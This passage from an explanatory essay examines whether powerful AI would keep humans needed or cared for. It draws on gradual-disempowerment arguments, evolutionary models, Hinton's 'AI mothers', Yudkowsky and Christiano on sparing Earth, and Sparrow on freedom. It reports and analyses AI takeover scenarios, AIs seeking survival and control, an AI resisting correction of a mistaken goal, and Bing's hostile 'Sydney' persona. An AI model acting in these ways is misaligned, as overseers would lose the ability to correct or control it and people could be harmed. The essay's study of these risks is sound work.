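The 52 percent depends on the chosen numbers, and nobody knows the real ones. Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of values, with no self-repair and no everyday rewards. Helpfulness reached the necessary level in only 2.4 percent of them. Adding a reward worth 20 percent of normal growth raised this to 36 percent. They warn that these percentages aren't probabilities, because they picked the ranges for illustration. Still, the comparison suggests that waiting to be needed in an emergency gives AIs a much weaker reason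 to help than rewarding them regularly.

### What the model assumes

The model assumes that self-directed AIs harm people, and it doesn't derive the harm from anything the AIs do. An AI that used all its resources to copy itself might take over farmland, or it might work in a desert and hardly affect anyone. The human declines in the model are therefore only as believable as that assumption.

The model also measures AIs' independence from people rather than their intelligence. A highly intelligent AI might depend on technicians for a century, and a simple machine that could repair itself would not need them at all. So the results support the vulnerability claim only if greater capability makes AIs more independent. That is plausible, because a more capable AI could design better repair robots, but building the robots and their factories might take much longer than designing them.

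Lo and Zhao's main result also requires the copies in a lineage to choose separately, so that some help while others don't. If they all make the same choice, either every copy helps or none does, and the lineage can't insure itself by having a fifth of them help. With the table's numbers and perfect human judgement, helpfulness then disappears once self-repair is worth 0.6 percent of human repair, compared with about 20 percent when copies choose separately. This weakens Butler's case considerably, because copies of one AI model often behave alike.

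### Why governments and markets serve people

People could become less necessary even if no AI repairs itself or seeks power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because these systems depend on human work and thought. That dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

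In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply a customer's coffee because they want her money, which she usually has because somebody wants her work. If AI did nearly all the work, wages might fall too low to live on. The economy could still grow, but much of it might consist of AI companies selling one another chips and electricity.

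Governments need workers to pay taxes, officials to carry out decisions and soldiers to defend them. Kulveit and colleagues think these needs helped persuade rulers to educate their people and give them political rights. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated police and weapons would remove that worry, and better surveillance could let rulers stop protests before they began.

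The loss of tax revenue would matter too. Suppose a government raises 90 percent of its revenue from workers, and a crackdown makes a tenth of them stop working. It loses 9 percent of its revenue. If workers provide only 10 percent and AI companies provide the rest, it loses 1 percent.

Oil states give some idea of what might follow. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if it lives largely on income from something like oil, which takes few workers to produce. Such governments can often keep the support of the army and other powerful groups without taxing most citizens or giving them much say. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose their reason to look after citizens. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia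 and Oman. Many citizens of those two countries receive generous public services but have little political power, so they depend on their rulers' choices.

The comparison also has exceptions. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. That suggests strong institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from ordinary workers. But Norway still needs its people to staff hospitals, pay taxes and serve in the army, so its example doesn't show what happens when a government can do without them.

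Culture depends on people to carry and spread ideas. A movement that taught its followers to stop eating would die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence has limited how harmful an idea could become and still spread. If AIs could also carry and spread ideas, an idea that ruined its human believers might survive anyway. As a mild early example, they cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 sometimes presented itself as "Sydney", a moody character that could be hostile to users. People posted the conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later AI models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

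### How one loss leads to another

One of these systems might correct another. If companies stopped needing workers, for instance, voters could ask the government to tax AI and share out the money. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on the government for their income at a time when the government depended less on them. The policy might still be the best one available, but it would move the danger from the market to the state. Companies that had grown rich from AI could also use that wealth to lobby against the tax.

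No AI has to plan any of this. Companies and ministries may adopt AI for the competitive reasons that Hendrycks gives, and a lonely person may talk to a chatbot because it is patient. Hendrycks expects the AIs to become selfish, but the same things could happen even if every AI did exactly what its user asked.

Reliable AI might speed up the loss of human skills. In a separate calculation, Lo and Zhao consider people who can either rely on AI or keep the ability to manage without it. If a serious AI failure has a 10 percent chance of occurring in a human generation, and staying independent reduces normal growth by 30 percent, selection favours keeping only a third of people independent. If the chance of failure falls to 3 percent, it favours only a tenth. The calculation again assumes that people inherit this choice, but a company would be similarly tempted to stop paying backup staff as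 AI became more reliable.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. People might stay comfortable but lose their influence, which would make them safe dependents at best. Or they might be priced out of land and energy, as in Moravec's free market. Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching for early signs of the change by measuring, for example, how many major company decisions AIs make and how much of the economy's output comes from AI. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

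### Would people own the machines, or resist them?

The AI Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* calls the economic part of this argument "unconvincing as stated", though its author finds the overall idea interesting and perhaps plausible. People who lost their wages could keep some economic influence through income from shares or benefits. If people owned most of the economy, companies would still have to make what those people wanted to buy.

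But owning something is different from being needed, and owners, like Hanson's retired people, would depend on the law. Ordinary investors might also miss much of the growth if it came from new companies whose shares they couldn't buy.

Other critics expect a small group of people to end up with power. A president with automated police and a few very profitable companies might not need the rest of the population. This is a serious objection to the claim that humanity as a whole will lose control, but most people could be in as much danger from such a ruler as from a machine that doesn't need them.

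Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe how each loss of influence leads to further losses, but not how people might notice, organise and push back. He also argues that beliefs about a technology can change what happens. If enough customers believe a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expected AI to make them powerless might strike, ban it or start a conflict long before it could.

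Jedlička is right that a forecast shouldn't assume everyone will stay passive. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they think competition and lobbying would weaken it. Much of people's power to resist also comes from being needed. A dockers' strike works because ships can't be unloaded without them, and it would achieve nothing at a port that was already automated. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, when most people still have jobs and may see little reason to resist.

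Barnett raised a moral objection in a comment on Kulveit's 2025 forum post introducing the paper. He suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good if we consider everyone's interests impartially. For example, the aristocracy lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, and few people now regret it.

The example shows that a group can lose power without coming to serious harm. But aristocrats lost their power to other people, whose welfare plainly mattered, and the aristocrats' children could become bankers or engineers, whereas humans couldn't join the AIs in the same way. Whether anyone gained from human decline would depend on whether the AIs could have good lives. Even if they could, that would answer Barnett's question about what is best overall, but not whether the humans would be safe.

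### Essential but subordinate

People and AIs might also become so dependent on each other that natural selection acted on them as a single unit. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey compares this possibility to the origin of complex cells. More than a billion years ago, one microbe began living inside another. Its descendants became mitochondria, which supply most of our cells' energy. The two lineages once reproduced separately, but eventually neither could survive without the other.

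Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that outside arrangements can start such a process before the partners have any tendency to cooperate. He describes an experiment in which red bacteria and faster-growing green bacteria shared 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, researchers kept the 30 wells closest to yellow, the colour of an equal mix, and used each to start two new wells. After 35 rounds, the wells still contained both colours. When the researchers chose wells at random instead, the green bacteria took over every one. Selecting whole communities kept the red bacteria alive even though they were losing to the green within each well.

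Society could pair people with AIs in a similar way. Rainey imagines a rule that gives every child a copy of the AI their parents used, including what it has learned. Families would then have different combinations of people and AI and pass them on to their children. If some combinations left more descendants than others, selection would act on the person and the AI together. Over time, it could make each more dependent on the other, until they no longer needed the rule.

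*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes two other routes. AIs might evolve as separate lineages and then form partnerships with people. Or AI systems that didn't reproduce might change human evolution by affecting who prospered, though Rainey doesn't think this alone would create a new kind of individual. He also suggests that a business could store its routines and knowledge in an AI, then copy the AI to start new branches. Competition would favour the branches that copied themselves most reliably, and those branches might keep only staff who followed the AI's instructions.

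All of this is speculative, and for families it would be slow. The bacteria went through 35 rounds of selection in 70 days, while 35 human generations would take about 900 years. Laws and technology would probably change many times in that period. Businesses can open branches much faster, so Rainey's business example is more pressing. An employer could stop copying the AI or change its instructions, but that might become harder once the employer's own income depended on the AI.

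Rainey's comparison is most useful as a warning that a needed agent can survive and still lose its independence. Descendants of the microbe that became the mitochondrion live in nearly every complex cell on Earth, but they have lost most of its genes, and the cell's nucleus now controls much of what they do. Rainey thinks people could end up in the same position, and that having created AI wouldn't protect them. Our cells would die without mitochondria, yet they routinely break down old ones and reuse the parts.

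## Could the more capable choose to look after the less capable, and would that last?

Cells keep their mitochondria because they need them, but people also look after animals they don't need, such as an old cat that no longer catches mice. If a stronger party cared about a weaker one in this way, the weaker one could be safe without weapons, useful work or anything to sell. Its safety would depend entirely on the stronger party's values and on whether they lasted.

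### Mothers and babies

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks that once AI is far more intelligent than people, the only good outcome is for it to look after them. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that a smart AI agent would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Fortune, 2025). He therefore thinks it is a mistake to rely on keeping AI submissive, and wants developers to give it something like a maternal instinct so that it would protect people even when it could outwit them. According to TechCentral.ie, he has said that people need "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because they can fire an assistant but not their mother.

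Hinton's evidence is that a baby controls its mother, which he called "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Cowen had already suggested others in Marginal Revolution's *The canine model of AGI* (2023). Dogs, and for some people cats, also get much smarter humans to do things for them. Dogs evolved alongside people and won their affection, and owners now buy them toys, clothes and advanced surgery. A company board that can dismiss its engineers is another example, though its power comes from law instead of affection. So Hinton is wrong that there is only one case, but dogs strengthen his argument by showing that care can extend to another species.

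"Control" is also too strong a word for what a baby does. A baby can get milk by crying, but she can't choose where the family lives or refuse a vaccination. Her mother decides what is good for her. An AI with a mother's instincts might likewise look after people very well without obeying them.

Natural selection gave human mothers their instincts, because mothers who neglected their babies left fewer descendants. AI systems have no such history with people, so developers would have to supply the instinct. Hinton said he didn't know how to do that technically, according to Entrepreneur. Training an AI to behave kindly isn't enough, because a chatbot that comforts its users may have learned only that people rate comforting replies highly.

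A copy of natural maternal care might not be good enough anyway. Many animals abandon or even eat their young when food is short, and human mothers usually care much more about their own children than about anyone else's. TechCentral.ie calls the proposal sexist, which is a fair complaint about the wording, but the idea doesn't depend on the parent being a woman. Adoptive parents may be a better comparison, since they devote themselves to children who aren't their relatives.

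Hinton expects AI mothers to keep caring for people because most "won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct", according to Futurism's *Mommy Issues*. Like Bostrom's sand-counter, they would have a reason to resist a new goal. But an AI whose care was slightly wrong, such as one convinced that people are safest indoors, would also have a reason to resist correction, and nobody could remove it.

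### The price of Earth's sunlight

People might survive even if AI cared about them much less than a mother would. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has argued that a little concern might be enough, because a very powerful AI could spare humanity while giving up almost nothing. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares reply that the AI would still need a reason to give up even that little.

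In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky puts a figure on the price. He imagines AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors and asks what it would lose by leaving a gap so that sunlight could still reach Earth. His answer, which he got from an OpenAI model, is 4.54 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. We can check this by dividing the area of the disc that Earth presents to the Sun by the area of a sphere with the same radius as Earth's orbit:

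πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

With an Earth radius R of 6,371 kilometres and a distance d of 149.6 million kilometres, this gives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the figure is right.

The same fraction of $170 billion, Yudkowsky's figure for the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, is about $77. Arnault could easily send a stranger $77, but his wealth doesn't make him want to. Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault spent his whole fortune on random $77 purchases, he probably wouldn't buy any given item. He would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are far more things than that to buy.

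The two sides therefore agree that sparing people would be cheap. Let v be the value an AI places on sparing people, as a fraction of the value it places on everything it could do with the Sun's output. If sunlight is the only cost, the AI will spare them when

v > 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Christiano thinks v may well be large enough. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can yet make AI care about people. Unless someone deliberately does so, they expect v to be zero, in which case the Sun's brightness would make no difference.

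The comparison with random purchases probably understates v. Thorstad's objection to counting possible goals applies here too, since an AI trained on human writing is more likely to care slightly about people than about an arbitrary arrangement of rocks. But it might care about something that only resembles human welfare, such as smiling faces, and change people to suit that preference, much as people who were slightly fond of wolves eventually bred them into pugs.

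Yudkowsky's estimate of the share of sunlight an AI would give up to spare Earth also applies to an AI that has already spread through the solar system. An AI would start on Earth, where its mines and factories would compete with farms and might overheat the planet. Suppose it waited ten years so that it could move its industry into space without harming anyone. The Sun should shine for about another five billion years, so the AI would lose about two parts in a billion of the Sun's remaining output. That is more than four times the share it would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight, but still tiny. The AI could lose much more if it had rivals, because one of them might take everything during the delay.

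An AI that cared only slightly about people might also look for a way to satisfy that concern with the fewest resources. Yudkowsky points out that 800 billion watts could keep everyone alive, at 100 watts a person. That is less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that could turn energy into food efficiently could keep eight billion people alive in sealed rooms and use the rest of the sunlight itself. Christiano's argument is therefore much better evidence that people would survive than that they would live well.

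### Can care survive competition?

Yudkowsky also expects competition to remove AIs that would be content with little. If an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, OpenAI would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want AI that works tirelessly on hard problems, and he doubts such an AI would stop after using a few gigawatts. This is a good reason to expect ambitious AI, but an ambitious AI could also care about others. A surgeon may work eighty hours a week because she cares about her patients. Competition that removes unambitious agents would remove caring ones only if caring also put them at a disadvantage.

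A single payment the size of Earth's share of sunlight would hardly matter. If half of an AI population paid it and the other half didn't, their shares would still be almost exactly equal. But a cost that slows growth adds up over time. Suppose caring AIs and others start with equal resources, and g is the difference between their growth rates. With continuous compounding, the carers' share after t periods is

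1 / (1 + eᵍᵗ)

If the others grow at 10 percent per period, these are the results:

| Carers' growth per period | Carers' share after 1,000 periods |
|---|---|
| 9.99% | 47.5% |
| 9.9% | 27% |
| 9.5% | 0.7% |
| 9% | 0.005% |

Leaving Earth its sunlight wouldn't cause a gap like this on its own. If this slowed the carers' growth in the same proportion as it reduced their energy, and each period lasted a year, their share would take about 22 billion years to fall to 27 percent, long after the Sun has died. Other kinds of care could take up much more of an AI's resources, such as keeping its factories away from farmland, asking people's permission before building, or protecting people from AIs that didn't care about them.

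Growth at 10 percent also can't continue for 1,000 periods within one solar system. People now use about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun produces about 19 trillion times as much. AIs that started with 20 trillion watts between them would need a little over 300 periods to reach the Sun's full output. By then, carers growing at 9.9 percent would still have about 42 percent of the total, but carers growing at 9 percent would have about 4 percent. Care that slowed growth very little could therefore last for as long as there was room to grow, while care that slowed it more might nearly disappear.

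Even carers with a small share, such as 4 percent of the Sun's output, would have enough energy to feed every human being. Their ability to defend people is less certain. If the other AIs wanted Earth, the carers would have to deter an attack, and this would become harder as their share shrank. They might also be tempted to care less in order to keep up. Anthropic made a decision of this kind in February 2026, when it dropped its promise that it would pause development whatever its position in the race.

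Caring AIs would remove their competitive disadvantage if they enforced a levy on the other AIs, like the one that could preserve music and holidays, while they were still strong enough to do so. A caring singleton would have no rivals to keep up with, though its values could still change through error.

### Life as a pet

In 1970, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said of computers that had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) describes how his pet rabbit accidentally bit his finger. A tiger might have killed him, which is why people usually keep pets that are smaller and weaker than themselves. He compares living beside more intelligent AI to sleeping next to a tiger for the rest of our lives, and thinks humanity has little control over its future.

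Smith nevertheless hopes that AIs would be "pretty nice to us" and treat people as "well-cared-for pets". Boudry, who quotes him in an essay for Human Progress, asks why AIs would want to dominate the world at all, let alone keep pets. He thinks an intelligence could understand a great deal without wanting anything. He recommends giving AIs only goals that apply while they are running and that people can change at any time, along with an explicit rule against resisting shutdown.

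If Boudry is right, people would stay in control and wouldn't need a kind owner. But an AI that wanted nothing wouldn't want to protect people either, so their safety would depend on whoever gave it instructions. If he is wrong and AIs do acquire lasting goals of their own, his question still applies, because an AI that wanted only paperclips would have no use for people as pets. People would be treated well only if the AI valued them, which is why Minsky said we would have to be lucky.

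A pet can live pleasantly in its owner's care. In a blog post about the place of humans in a machine society, Klee describes a dog called Jasper, who can't turn doorknobs or open food containers. Jasper contributes nothing productive, and his owner provides everything he needs. Klee points out that Jasper still couldn't take part in the world around him even if he became smarter or stronger. Klee imagines his children living in a similar way in 2095 and wondering how anyone put up with having to work and clean.

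Even a generous owner may give a pet the wrong things. Cowen suspects that dogs would rather have more meat than some of the things their owners pay for. Dogs can't explain this, but people could tell an AI what they wanted, and a caring AI would presumably listen. It might still refuse some requests, as parents do when children ask for sweets.

### Being well treated and being free

In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow uses Philip Pettit's theory of freedom to argue that being a pet is bad even if the owner is always kind. In this theory, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to follow the other's interests as the other sees them. A dog allowed to roam the house is therefore still unfree, because its owner could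 confine it at any time.

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only for people's benefit would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. An AI could instead ask people what they wanted and carry out their decisions, as a civil service does for a government. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but points out that people could not remove a superintelligent AI that stopped listening to them, the way citizens can remove a bad government.

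An AI that was guaranteed never to want to harm people is a harder case. Sparrow admits that it stretches the theory, but thinks people would still be unfree because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. We don't feel unfree around friends who are strong enough to injure us, but the law protects us if we have misjudged a friend, and it could do little against a superintelligent AI. Sparrow says people would be free only if the AI's design made it impossible for it to want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could build such an AI, and notes that making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of what is good for people.

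Pettit suggests checking whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects humans to fail this test with AI. They might try to please it as cats and dogs please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it would react. Sparrow concludes that we should reconsider doing AI research at all if it might lead to superintelligence, though he allows that people might sometimes be right to agree to become pets.

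Sparrow's argument about freedom is convincing, but freedom comes in degrees. Costa Rica couldn't stop the United States if it invaded, yet it elects its own government and makes its own laws. A human society under a restrained AI might have nearly as much say over its own affairs as Costa Rica does. It would have far less if the AI also chose its laws, even wise ones. Many people would still prefer a comfortable life under such an AI to extinction, and Sparrow's argument gives them no reason to think they are wrong.

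### How care could change people

Generations of breeding have made many dogs smaller, tamer and less able to look after themselves than the wolves they descend from. Some have such flat faces that they struggle to breathe. People often bred for these features because they liked them, so affection can lead people to harm the animals they breed. The changes can also remain when people no longer look after the dogs, as they do in feral dogs.

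The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* argues that helpful AI is more likely to make people dependent and domesticated than to annihilate them. Domesticating people through breeding would take many generations, unless AI chose which embryos parents had. People could lose the skills to manage without AI much sooner, even if it was willing to let them go.

A comfortable population could also shrink without anyone harming it. Smith (2025), in *My thoughts on AI safety*, suggests that wider literacy and lower child mortality may already have condemned humanity "to dwindle comfortably into nothingness". If each generation were a third smaller than the last, eight billion people would become about 2.4 million after twenty generations, or roughly 500 years, though everyone might be healthy, free and content throughout. An AI might want to make people have more children if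 it valued the survival of the species, but it would leave the choice to them if it valued their freedom.

In a 2024 series of essays on otherness and control, Carlsmith looks for a stance between affection and domination. He opens with Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and spent many summers among them in Alaska until one killed him in 2003. Being gentle towards a very different kind of mind doesn't guarantee gentleness in return. But Carlsmith is also wary of trying to control everyone whose values differ from one's own, because people disagree with one another too.

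He takes hope from the human practice of respecting boundaries, which doesn't require people to share values or even like each other. A mother may throw away her grown son's cigarettes because she loves him, while a neighbour who respects his boundaries will leave the cigarettes alone even if she thinks he is a fool. If AI respected people's boundaries in this way, people could go on running their own lives. But those who could no longer earn a living would need more than this, because an agent can respect someone's boundaries and still let them starve.
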